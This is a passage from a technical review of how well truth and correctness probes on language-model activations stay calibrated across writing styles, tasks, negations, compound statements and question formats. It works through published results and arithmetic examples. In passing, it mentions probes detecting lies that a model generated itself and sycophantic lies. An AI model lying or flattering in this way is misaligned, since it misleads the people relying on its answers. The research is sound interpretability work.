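On the 200 test statements in each style, the raw ECE ranged from 0.19 to 0.40, well above the roughly 0.07 expected from sampling noise with 200 evenly spread scores. Much of the error was there before any change of style, since the average ECE was 0.22 on textbook statements and 0.31 in the other three styles. A likely reason is that the probes had only 800 training statements for their 2,304 to 4,096 weights.

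The writing styles also introduced offsets in the probe's scores. In every style, half the test statements are correct, so a probe without an offset should classify about half of them as correct at a cutoff of 0.5. The actual shares can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores that Mishra and colleagues report.

| Model | Textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Casual post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
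| Gemma-2-2B | 46% | 72% | 29% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47% | 58% | 8% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 47% | 79% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 37% | 75% | 32% |

All four models' probes accepted too few casual posts. Clinical notes lowered the scores for the two Gemma models and raised them for the other two, so no single correction would work for all four. The Gemma-3-4B probe accepted only 8% of the clinical notes, although it still ranked them better than chance (AUROC 0.61).

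The best cutoff varied even more. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patient style, 1.00 after rounding for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual posts. These cutoffs span more than eight logits. A single probe would probably be more stable than these numbers suggest. Mishra and colleagues chose each cutoff on the 200 statements they tested it on, and many cutoffs did almost equally well. In the patient style, moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.97 raised accuracy from 0.645 to 0.675, a gain of six statements. The four cutoffs may also come from different layers, because they again chose the best layer separately for each style.

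Some confident errors were unrelated to an overall offset. For one question about p-values, the Llama-3-8B probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right one 0.003. Platt scaling made these scores less extreme, at 0.795 and 0.249, but could not reverse their order. In the patient and casual styles, most of the highest-confidence errors that Mishra and colleagues inspected were plausible wrong answers that the probe accepted. The probe also rejected some correct answers that contained a negation.

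To test recalibration, they fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on half of the held-out questions and measured ECE on the other half, about 100 statements per style.

| Style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual post | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
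| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The noise floor for a test set of this size is roughly 0.08 to 0.10. The textbook result after Platt scaling is within that range, so it is not evidence of remaining miscalibration. The other three styles are 0.04 to 0.08 above the noise floor, which suggests that their error is real but much smaller than the raw figures. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and style fell below 0.05, and that could easily be due to chance.

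Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression overfitted the small calibration set. Overfitting alone does not explain why isotonic regression worked almost as well as Platt scaling on textbook statements and so much worse elsewhere, since the sample size was similar. The pattern would make sense if they fitted both methods on textbook statements and applied them unchanged to the other styles. Their description of the procedure is consistent with this, but also with a separate fit for each style. The table therefore shows either how well a correction fitted on textbook statements works on other styles, or how well calibration works when labels from the new style are available.

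The study measured ECE only across writing styles, so we do not know how well calibrated the probes were on MMLU-medical or MedMCQA. Under the normal model above, we estimate that a calibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.56 would give nearly every statement a score between 0.39 and 0.61. Scores near 0 and 1, which were common on MedQA, would be far too confident on MedMCQA.

### Is there a common truth direction?

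If a language model represented truth along the same direction for every subject, a probe that found this direction would rank statements well in every subject, and only the offset and scale of its scores would need correcting. Marks and Tegmark tested this on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes transferred better between subjects in the larger models and when trained on statements together with their opposites, such as "larger than" with "smaller than".

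Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that training on statements and their opposites helps because a probe can pick up other features that accompany truth in its training data. For example, a close association between the city and the country in a statement usually means that the statement is true if it is affirmative and false if it is negated. Training on both kinds discourages the probe from relying on this association.

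Wording alone does not explain how well the published probes transfer between datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short sequences of characters and words from the same statements, without using the model's activations. These classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate within the two sets of number comparisons, so a probe's high accuracy there is weak evidence about the model. But a text classifier trained on number comparisons was at chance (49%) on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

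These experiments measure how well probes rank statements, but they don't test offsets, because Marks and Tegmark centered each dataset and used probes without an intercept to study directions. Someone scoring a single new statement can't center it this way, because they have no dataset average to subtract.

Other researchers found much weaker transfer on more varied tasks. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA that was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. They take this as a sign that the probe had learned nothing about truth in general. However, accuracy at a fixed cutoff can't establish that, because a probe could rank every true statement above every false one and still be only 50% accurate on balanced data if its scores were offset far enough.

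In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by measuring AUROC. They trained correctness probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and tested each probe on all seven. Probes trained on three sets of factual questions worked on one another's data, but transfer between most other pairs of datasets was poor. Azizian and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues both report that Orgad and colleagues (2025) had found a similar pattern, in which probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills but failed between different families of tasks.

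Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' weight vectors. For Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the probes for two of the factual datasets had a similarity above 0.7. Pairs with more similar weights also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. The team also trained sparse probes, which use only some entries of each activation. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of those entries.

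"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. Two random vectors with 3,584 entries have a cosine of magnitude about 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.3 suggests that two probes have something in common. Two probes with a low cosine can also produce almost the same logits if their weights differ only in directions along which activations hardly vary. Such differences arise easily when probes have thousands of weights and limited training data.

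*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a version of cosine similarity that accounts for variation in activations to predict how well probes transfer between domains. This measure achieved an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.35 for ordinary cosine similarity in Azizian and colleagues' study. The probes transferred well between most of the domains tested, which included definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies and on a type of lying in which the usual expectations are reversed.

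The paper concludes that models have some truth directions that apply broadly and others that apply only to particular domains. A probe trained on one domain can rely on a direction specific to that domain and transfer badly, even though a shared direction exists.

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret joint training. In both studies, a single probe trained on all the domains worked well on all of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes this to confirm shared directions. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well, as we would expect if the tasks used separate directions that did not interfere with one another. Good results from joint training are therefore compatible with both views.

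Leaving the target task out of training is a better test of generalization. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of seven datasets and tested them on the one left out. AUROC fell substantially whichever dataset was left out. They also used labels from the target task to search for the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, but this combination still did worse than a probe trained on the target task. Any direction shared across these seven tasks was therefore too weak to replace task-specific training.

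The same experiment also measured how often the probes accepted answers at their default cutoff, which is closer to a test of calibration. In the unfamiliar task, they accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers and only 52% of right ones. In the worst fifth of cases, they accepted at least 69% of wrong answers. These rates depend on both the cutoff and how well the probes rank answers, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from offsets.

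The gaps between tasks also limit a standard correction for covariate shift, which is to give more weight to training items that resemble the target data. This can help, but Afrin and Shihab note that the training data must cover the range of the target data. In Azizian and colleagues' plots of activations, most tasks form separate clusters, and right and wrong answers differ little by comparison. Such plots can exaggerate gaps, but if the clusters really are separate, few training items will resemble the target data.

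### Rewording with the meaning unchanged

A probe might fail on reworded statements because its weights are wrong for the new wording, or because the activations no longer separate true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the second possibility by training new probes on the altered text. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

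Perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model, served as the measure of how unusual each version was. On simple true-false statements, new probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with the original wording, and AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The decline was steepest on MMLU. It appeared in all the model families tested, and even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

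Recalibration could not undo this loss, because even probes trained on the altered text ranked statements less well. Mishra and colleagues consider their results milder. Clinical notes and casual posts had perplexities six to seven times as high as the original MedQA text, yet the textbook probes' AUROC fell by only 0.15 on the notes and 0.08 on the posts. But the clinical-note result partly supports Haller and colleagues, since retraining on clinical notes recovered only about a third of the loss.

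Most of this research measured ranking or accuracy, as the table shows.

| Study | What changed | What it measured on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Subject and sentence form | Accuracy after centering |
| Liu and colleagues | Task | Accuracy |
| Azizian and colleagues | Task | AUROC, and error rates at a cutoff |
| Haller and colleagues | Wording, with new probes | AUROC |
| Mishra and colleagues | Style | AUROC, accuracy and ECE |
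| Mishra and colleagues | Specialty and dataset | AUROC |

### More diverse training data

Training on several styles or datasets can reduce offsets. If the training data include two styles whose average activations differ by d, weights w with a large w·d give the two styles different scores for reasons unrelated to truth, which increases the training loss. Training therefore favours weights nearly perpendicular to d. This helps only with differences that occur in the training data. Six datasets provide at most five independent differences between their averages, while the activation space has thousands of dimensions.

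In the medical study, training probes on a mix of all four styles helped most in the styles where transfer had been worst. At a fixed layer, it raised AUROC by an average of 0.06 in the three non-textbook styles and lowered it by at most 0.03 in the textbook style. But the benefit may have come from including the patient style rather than from variety, because probes trained only on that style averaged 0.728 over all four test styles, compared with 0.729 for the mixed probes.

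Liu and colleagues used much more varied training data. They trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on eight others, from three kinds of task that were absent from training: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarization. Accuracy was about 70%, which was 14 percentage points higher than for a probe trained on a single dataset. The number of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good results.

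Their wrong answers came from multiple-choice options, from altered facts or from GPT models asked to write convincing falsehoods. The probe therefore didn't have to recognize the tested model's own mistakes. Generated falsehoods may share features that have little to do with truth, like the greater length of Sonnet's answers in the medical study.

Correctness probes on a model's own answers have done worse with fewer datasets. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) adds a few vectors to the model's input and trains them together with the probe's weights, while the model stays fixed. On new questions from the training dataset, this beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, by up to 0.11 in AUROC. To test transfer, Mrykhin and Malykh used Gemma 3 12B, training on two of their three datasets and testing on the third.

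| Test dataset | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, prompt-embedding probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The extra vectors helped on trivia but hurt on mathematics, and most of the results were close to chance. The training splits each had 6,473 to 10,000 examples, so a shortage of examples was probably not the main problem. Azizian and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, which combined 16 small neural networks and learned which to use for each input. It transferred no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

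These results are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that the number of datasets matters more than the number of examples, but the studies differ too much in models, labels and measures to show how many datasets are enough. None of the three studies reports calibration error on the datasets left out of training, so it remains untested whether more varied training data also reduces offsets there.

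## Negated, conjunctive and disjunctive statements

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but leaves most of its words unchanged. A probe fitted only on affirmative statements can therefore be confidently wrong about most negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found this failure when they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30b. They trained it on six sets of affirmative statements, then tested it on scientific facts and on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

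| Layer | Accuracy, affirmative facts | Accuracy, negated facts | Accuracy, negated facts, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 56 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

An offset alone can lower accuracy on a balanced set only to about 0.5, so the ranking itself must have partly reversed.

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy was still poor, and they concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that accompanies truth in the training data. But the negations made up only about 3% of the training statements, so a probe could get them wrong with little effect on its training loss.

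### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

One such feature is how predictable the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of statements and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe that relies on predictability will therefore score many false negated statements above true ones. Marks and Tegmark confirmed this by training probes to separate probable from improbable text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative.

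Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain the failure with two directions in activation space. One separates true from false statements whatever their grammatical polarity, meaning whether they are affirmative or negated. The other also separates true from false, but in opposite ways for the two polarities. In symbols, the activation is approximately

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

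Here μ is the average activation for that topic and polarity. The truth value τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction is t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction is t_P. True and false affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P.

For a linear probe, let g = w·t_G and k = w·t_P. Apart from an offset, the probe's logit is τ(g + k) for an affirmative statement and τ(g − k) for a negated one. The next table shows four invented probes with no offset.

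| g | k | Scores of true and false affirmative statements | Scores of true and false negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

All four probes behave identically on affirmative statements, so testing on affirmative data can't distinguish them. On negated statements, the second probe is underconfident, the third is uninformative, and the fourth makes reversed predictions with high confidence. The word "not" can also change μ, which would add an offset to any of the four.

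Training on both polarities penalizes a large k because g + k and g − k must then both be positive. Bürger and colleagues' classifier learns both directions from simple affirmative and negated statements. *Truth is Universal* reports that it reached 95% accuracy on 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself generated lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression, but accuracy does not measure whether the scores are calibrated. Bürger and colleagues concede that t_G may itself combine several features, in which case a different change in the data could cause a similar failure.

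### The reversal fades in later layers

Poulis and colleagues measured how the share of truth-related variation in the activations explained by each of the two directions changes across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | the larger of the two |

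These shares fit the probe results. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements has weights proportional to t_G + t_P. If the two directions are perpendicular, g and k are proportional to the squared lengths of t_G and t_P, and the probe ranks negated statements in reverse wherever t_P is longer. This is only a rough guide because Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, but it fits the reversal at layers 4 to 10. Their probes ranked negations well from the middle layers onwards.

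Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition during processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had already seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the directions separating true from false city statements were opposite for affirmative and negated statements. They then became perpendicular and finally aligned.

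A later layer is therefore a better choice when the data contain negations, even if an early layer does equally well on affirmative test statements. Choosing a later layer doesn't guarantee calibrated scores, however. Poulis and colleagues measured only AUROC, which would not reveal an offset between the scores for affirmative and negated statements or a smaller gap between true and false negations.

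When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, probes trained on the bare statements ranked affirmative and negated city statements much worse at some layers. Most of the change came from "Answer:". Without it, the probe directions stayed close to those for bare statements.

### Is the fault in the probe, the model or the layer?

The replies to Levinstein and Herrmann explain the problem differently. Marks and Tegmark partly blame the training data. After they added negated city statements, half the training statements were negated, compared with about 3% in the earlier experiment. Transfer improved, but the gain came mainly from negated Spanish translations.

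*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2025) attributes the inconsistency to weaker language models and argues that simple probes are adequate. In its tests, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated statements better than chance on all six topics for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but on none for Llama-2-7B.

However, they probed only one layer of each model, which for Llama-2-7B was layer 12 of 32. The reversal might have faded in later layers, so we can't tell from their result whether the model was too weak or the layer too early. Layer choice is not the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann found below-chance accuracy at the very end of LLaMA 30b. Their probes were also nonlinear and read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, although preliminary tests suggested that the choice of token made little difference.

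All these replies concern negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a more general objection in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They point out that any usable training set consists of well-settled facts, and for these, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online. Adding negations can't separate truth from common belief, because negating a statement reverses both whether it is true and whether most people believe it. A probe that tracked common belief could be well calibrated on city locations but very overconfident on popular misconceptions. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple statements can't rule this out.

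### A reversed ranking with confident scores

The calibration error of a reversed probe depends on how sharp its scores are. Suppose half of a set of negated statements are true, and a probe gives every true statement a logit of −4 and every false one a logit of 4. Its AUROC is 0. The table shows the effect of dividing the logits by different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score of true statements | Score of false statements | ECE | Brier score |
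|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

At a temperature of 1, ECE is close to its maximum of 1. No positive temperature can fix this, because the order of the scores stays reversed and raising the temperature only moves them towards 0.5. A negative temperature corrects the ranking here but would reverse the scores of affirmative statements.

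Mixing affirmative and negated statements can hide the problem. Suppose the same probe scores every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement wrongly. If only 10% of the statements are negated, 90% of those scored 0.98 are true, so the ECE is only 0.08 and the AUROC is 0.90. If half are negated, statements scored 0.98 and statements scored 0.02 are both true half the time. Fixing the probe then requires either new weights or a separate correction for each polarity.

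These examples rest on arithmetic because no published study appears to report ECE for truth probes on negated or compound statements. Levinstein and Herrmann plotted calibration curves, but only for affirmative facts. Poulis and colleagues report AUROC for negations and conjunctions. Bao and colleagues do too, but they computed ECE only for question answering and summaries.

### Coherence tests for probe scores

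Probabilities of related statements constrain one another, which gives us a way to find faulty scores without labels. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For two statements A and B, this requires

P(A) + P(not A) = 1,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)),

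max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

If we have scores for both compounds, they must also satisfy P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose a probe gives A a score of 0.90, "not A" 0.40, B 0.70, "A and B" 0.50 and "A or B" 0.80. These scores break the probability rules for negation, conjunction and disjunction. The scores for A and "not A" sum to 1.30 instead of 1, "A and B" scores below the minimum of 0.60 implied by the scores for A and B, and "A or B" scores lower than A alone.

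| Quantity | Coherent value | Value from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) | 1 | 1.30 |
| P(A and B) | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.50 |
| P(A or B) | 0.90 to 1 | 0.80 |
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | equal to P(A or B), here 0.80 | 1.10 |

The bounds are most useful for confident scores. If A and B both score 0.95, their conjunction must score between 0.90 and 0.95, but if both score 0.50, it can score anywhere from 0 to 0.50.

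Hess and Levine describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues. It shows that, under any proper scoring rule, for every incoherent set of scores there is a coherent set that does better whichever statements are true. For the Brier score, this is the nearest coherent set by squared distance. In the example, the nearest coherent scores for A and "not A" are 0.75 and 0.25. Using them reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.170 to 0.125 if A is true, and from 1.170 to 1.125 if A is false.

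The negation test easily detects a reversed probe. If the probe in the temperature table is right about affirmative statements, a true statement and its false negation both score 0.98, and a false statement and its true negation both score 0.02. The sums are 1.96 and 0.04, whereas coherent scores would sum to 1. We have to check each pair separately because these sums average exactly 1 on balanced data. Moving each pair to the nearest coherent scores gives 0.50 and 0.50. This removes the false confidence but also discards the probe's correct classifications of affirmative statements, because we can't tell from the two scores which one is wrong.

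### Coherence as a training objective

One of the two penalties in Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search is the negation test. For a statement with score q₁ and its opposite with score q₂, the penalties add up to

(q₁ + q₂ − 1)² + min(q₁, q₂)².

Hess and Levine show that the first term equals twice the squared distance to the nearest coherent pair. The second term falls from 0.09 for scores of 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.0001 for scores of 0.99 and 0.01, which is why training favours extreme scores. Swapping the two scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that gets every pair wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every pair right. Other information is needed to determine which end of the scale means "true".

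*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* reports that this method also failed when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased statements with negations. It attributes the failure to the many properties besides truth that satisfy the same consistency condition. Hess and Levine propose training on larger sets of related statements, so that the scores of conjunctions and disjunctions must also be coherent.

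Coherent scores can still be badly calibrated. If a probe scores 100 statements at 0.95 and their negations at 0.05, every pair adds up to 1. But if only 70 of the statements are true, each score differs from the fraction that are true by 0.25, so ECE is 0.25. The negation test also can't detect logits that are too large in magnitude, because if a statement and its negation have logits z and −z, their scores still add up to 1 after we triple both logits.

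Conjunctions can expose this kind of overconfidence. Suppose two independent statements each have a 70% chance of being true, so their conjunction has a 49% chance. Tripling the logits of these probabilities gives scores of 0.93, 0.93 and 0.47. These scores are incoherent, because if two statements each have a probability of 0.93, their conjunction must have a probability of at least 0.85.

Calibrated scores can also be incoherent. The probe with g = k in the earlier table gives every negated statement a score of 0.50, which is calibrated if half of them are true. The affirmative statements score 0.95 or 0.05, so the scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1.45 or 0.55 instead of 1. A failed coherence test shows that at least some scores could be improved, but it doesn't measure calibration error.

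### Compound statements and their base rates

Joining statements with "and" or "or" changes the share that are true. If A and B are independent and each is true half the time, "A and B" is true 25% of the time and "A or B" is true 75% of the time. For a probe calibrated on balanced data, the base-rate correction would lower the logits of conjunctions by 1.10 and raise those of disjunctions by 1.10. If A and B are not independent, the conjunction's base rate can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and the disjunction's from 50% to 100%.

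The main published datasets remove this difference in base rate. Marks and Tegmark chose the two parts of each statement independently, making each part true with probability 71% (1/√2) for conjunctions and 29% for disjunctions, so that half the statements in each set are true. Poulis and colleagues use the same set of conjunctions and report that all their datasets are balanced. Results on these datasets therefore don't measure the offset that would arise if conjunctions had their natural base rate.

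Rebalancing also changes the mix of false conjunctions. In Marks and Tegmark's set, 83% of false conjunctions have exactly one false part, compared with 67% when each part is true half the time. If a probe scores conjunctions with one false part higher than those with two, its scores on false conjunctions will be distributed differently in the two cases. The base-rate correction is then only approximate, even for a probe calibrated on the rebalanced set.

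High AUROC on both conjunctions and disjunctions doesn't show that a probe distinguishes "and" from "or". A hypothetical probe could give each true part a logit of 2 and each false part a logit of −2, then add the logits regardless of the connecting word. On data balanced in Marks and Tegmark's way, it would give the following result.

| True parts | Score | Share of "and" statements | "And" statement is | Share of "or" statements | "Or" statement is |
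|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.98 | 50% | True | 9% | True |
| One | 0.50 | 41% | False | 41% | True |
| None | 0.02 | 9% | False | 50% | False |

The AUROC is 1 on each dataset, but the ECE is 0.22 on both, because statements with one true part score 0.50 when they should score near 0 for conjunctions and near 1 for disjunctions. Pooling the two datasets lowers the ECE to 0.01, because half of the statements that score 0.50 are then true, while the AUROC falls only to 0.91. The coherence bounds would detect the fault without labels. A true part scores 0.88 on its own and a false part scores 0.12, so their conjunction should score at most 0.12 and their disjunction at least 0.88, but both score 0.50.

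Marks and Tegmark's template for disjunctions begins "It is the case either that", which some readers would take to mean that only one part is true. Both parts are true in 17% of the disjunctions labelled true. A low score for one of these may reflect an exclusive reading of "or" rather than an error about the facts.

The available ranking results for simple compounds are encouraging. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues' probe for single statements about cities transferred well to conjunctions of two such statements. Bao and colleagues also found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B ranked both conjunctions and disjunctions better than chance, with stronger results for conjunctions on several topics.

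Probes were much worse at ranking true statements above false ones when the statements required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of nearly 1 on lists of two but only 0.57 on lists of five. Training on lists of five raised the latter to 0.82, so retraining recovered only part of the loss. Most of the remaining drop appeared when the list grew from two cities to three. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the need for genuine counting, since a model can check a list of two by comparing two facts.

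## Multiple-choice, true/false and open-ended questions

We can test a model on the same fact with a true/false statement, a multiple-choice question or an open-ended question. The format determines what text the model has processed when the probe reads its activation, what the label records and how often a guess is right. A probe that is calibrated in one format can therefore be badly miscalibrated in another, even when both formats test the same facts.

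### One question in three formats

TriviaQA includes a question about where in England the actor Judi Dench was born, and the answer is York. A multiple-choice version would list York and three other cities, and the model would answer with a letter. A true/false version could present the statement "Judi Dench was born in York", and the model would judge whether it is true.

| Format | Model's answer | Usual place to read the activation | Meaning of label 1 | Accuracy by guessing |
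|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | A letter | The letter, or the token before it | The letter matches the answer key | 25% |
| True/false | "True" or "False" | The end of the statement | The statement is true, or the verdict is right | 50% |
| Open-ended | "York" | The answer, or the token before it | A grader accepts the answer | Near 0% |

True/false questions allow two different labels. If the model rejects the statement that Dench was born in Leeds, the truth label is 0 but the correctness label is 1.

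With multiple-choice questions, we also have to choose which options to label, and this choice determines the base rate. If we label only the option the model picks, the base rate is the model's accuracy. If we label all four options, it is 25%. Some researchers keep the right option and one wrong one, which makes it 50%. Suppose we calibrate a probe on such pairs, with the wrong option drawn at random, and then use it to score all four options. The base-rate correction lowers each logit by 1.10, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.25.

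### Where the probe reads the activation

A probe that reads the activation before the model answers can only predict whether the model will get the question right. The probes in *No Answer Needed* (2025) read activations from the question alone, and their labels come from a single sampled answer. The ideal score is still the share of attempts that would be right, as it is with Kadavath and colleagues' repeated sampling, but the probe needs more questions to learn it from single answers.

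Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* probes activations at the last token between the reasoning and the answer, when the model may already have chosen an answer.

Reading activations at the answer tokens allows a probe to classify that particular answer. In a multiple-choice question, the letter "B" has no meaning without the text of option B. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) therefore considers reading activations at both the option letters and the option text, and trains probes to predict whether each option is correct. Open-ended answers can span several tokens and may be part of a longer sentence, so Orgad and colleagues read activations at the tokens that spell out the exact answer.

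We can also show the model an answer instead of letting it generate one. In early experiments for *Inside-Out* (2025), probes performed similarly whether the text presented the answer as the model's own reply or asked the model to verify it.

### How graders set the label

A string comparison is enough to grade a letter answer, but even simple formats can produce wrong labels. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that some of the labels used to train its probes were wrong because the model wrote "true" or "false" instead of "yes" or "no", or because the reference answer to a true/false question was stored as a letter.

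Open-ended answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice or true/false answers. If the question is where Judi Dench was born, a rule that accepts any answer containing "york" would accept "Yorkshire", which is too vague, but reject "Heworth", the part of York where she was born. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared three automatic graders with human graders on a model's answers in five subjects, measuring how far each grader's estimate of the model's accuracy was from the human estimate.

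| Grader | Average difference | Largest difference in one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer appears in the reply | 16.8 points | 22.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7 points | 14.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 4.5 points | 14.5 points |

If a probe is perfectly calibrated on a grader's labels, its mean score equals the grader's estimate of accuracy. Its ECE on human labels is therefore at least the difference between that estimate and the human one, which averages 0.17 for the first rule.

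### Guessing and recognizing the answer

Suppose a model knows the answer to a question with probability k and otherwise picks one of m options at random. It is then right with probability

s = k + (1 − k)/m.

| Probability of knowing | Open-ended | Four options | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

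A calibrated correctness probe for four-option questions would therefore give at least 0.25 to questions the model knows nothing about, and the same score would be far too high for open-ended questions. No single shift of the logits converts one column into another, because the logits for four-option and open-ended questions differ by 0.98 in the second row but only 0.35 in the last. If the guessing model holds, we can solve the formula for k instead. However, real scores can fall below 1/m, because a common misconception can make a model do worse than chance.

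We can check this formula against results from Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025). *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* tested four models on the same 14,042 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, with and without answer options. The middle column below shows the multiple-choice accuracy we would expect if the options helped only by letting the model guess when it didn't know the answer.

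| Model | Open-ended accuracy | Expected with guessing | Actual multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 47.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.5% | 59.1% | 77.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 45.1% | 58.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.5% | 61.4% | 81.8% |

Guessing explains only about half of the difference. The models probably also recognized answers they could not produce, or ruled out some of the options. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, since open-ended answers had a limit of 30 tokens and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded them. Some questions also make little sense without their options, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not make an open-ended version of the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark.

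Because the questions are the same, subject and difficulty do not explain the gap. Many comparisons between formats lack this control. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to state their confidence on several question sets. The models were mostly underconfident on four-option science questions and overconfident on five-option logic questions, but the logic questions were also much harder.

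To vary difficulty within one format, Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death and state how likely the prediction was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the narrowest range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For easier ranges, they tended to be underconfident. Difficulty alone can change whether models are overconfident or underconfident, so the number of options may not be the cause of this difference in the other sets.

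### Truth probes applied to questions

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on simple statements stay calibrated on questions. They used 70% of a collection of true and false statements on six topics, including negated ones, and read the final token at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained four types of probe:

- logistic regression
- a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers
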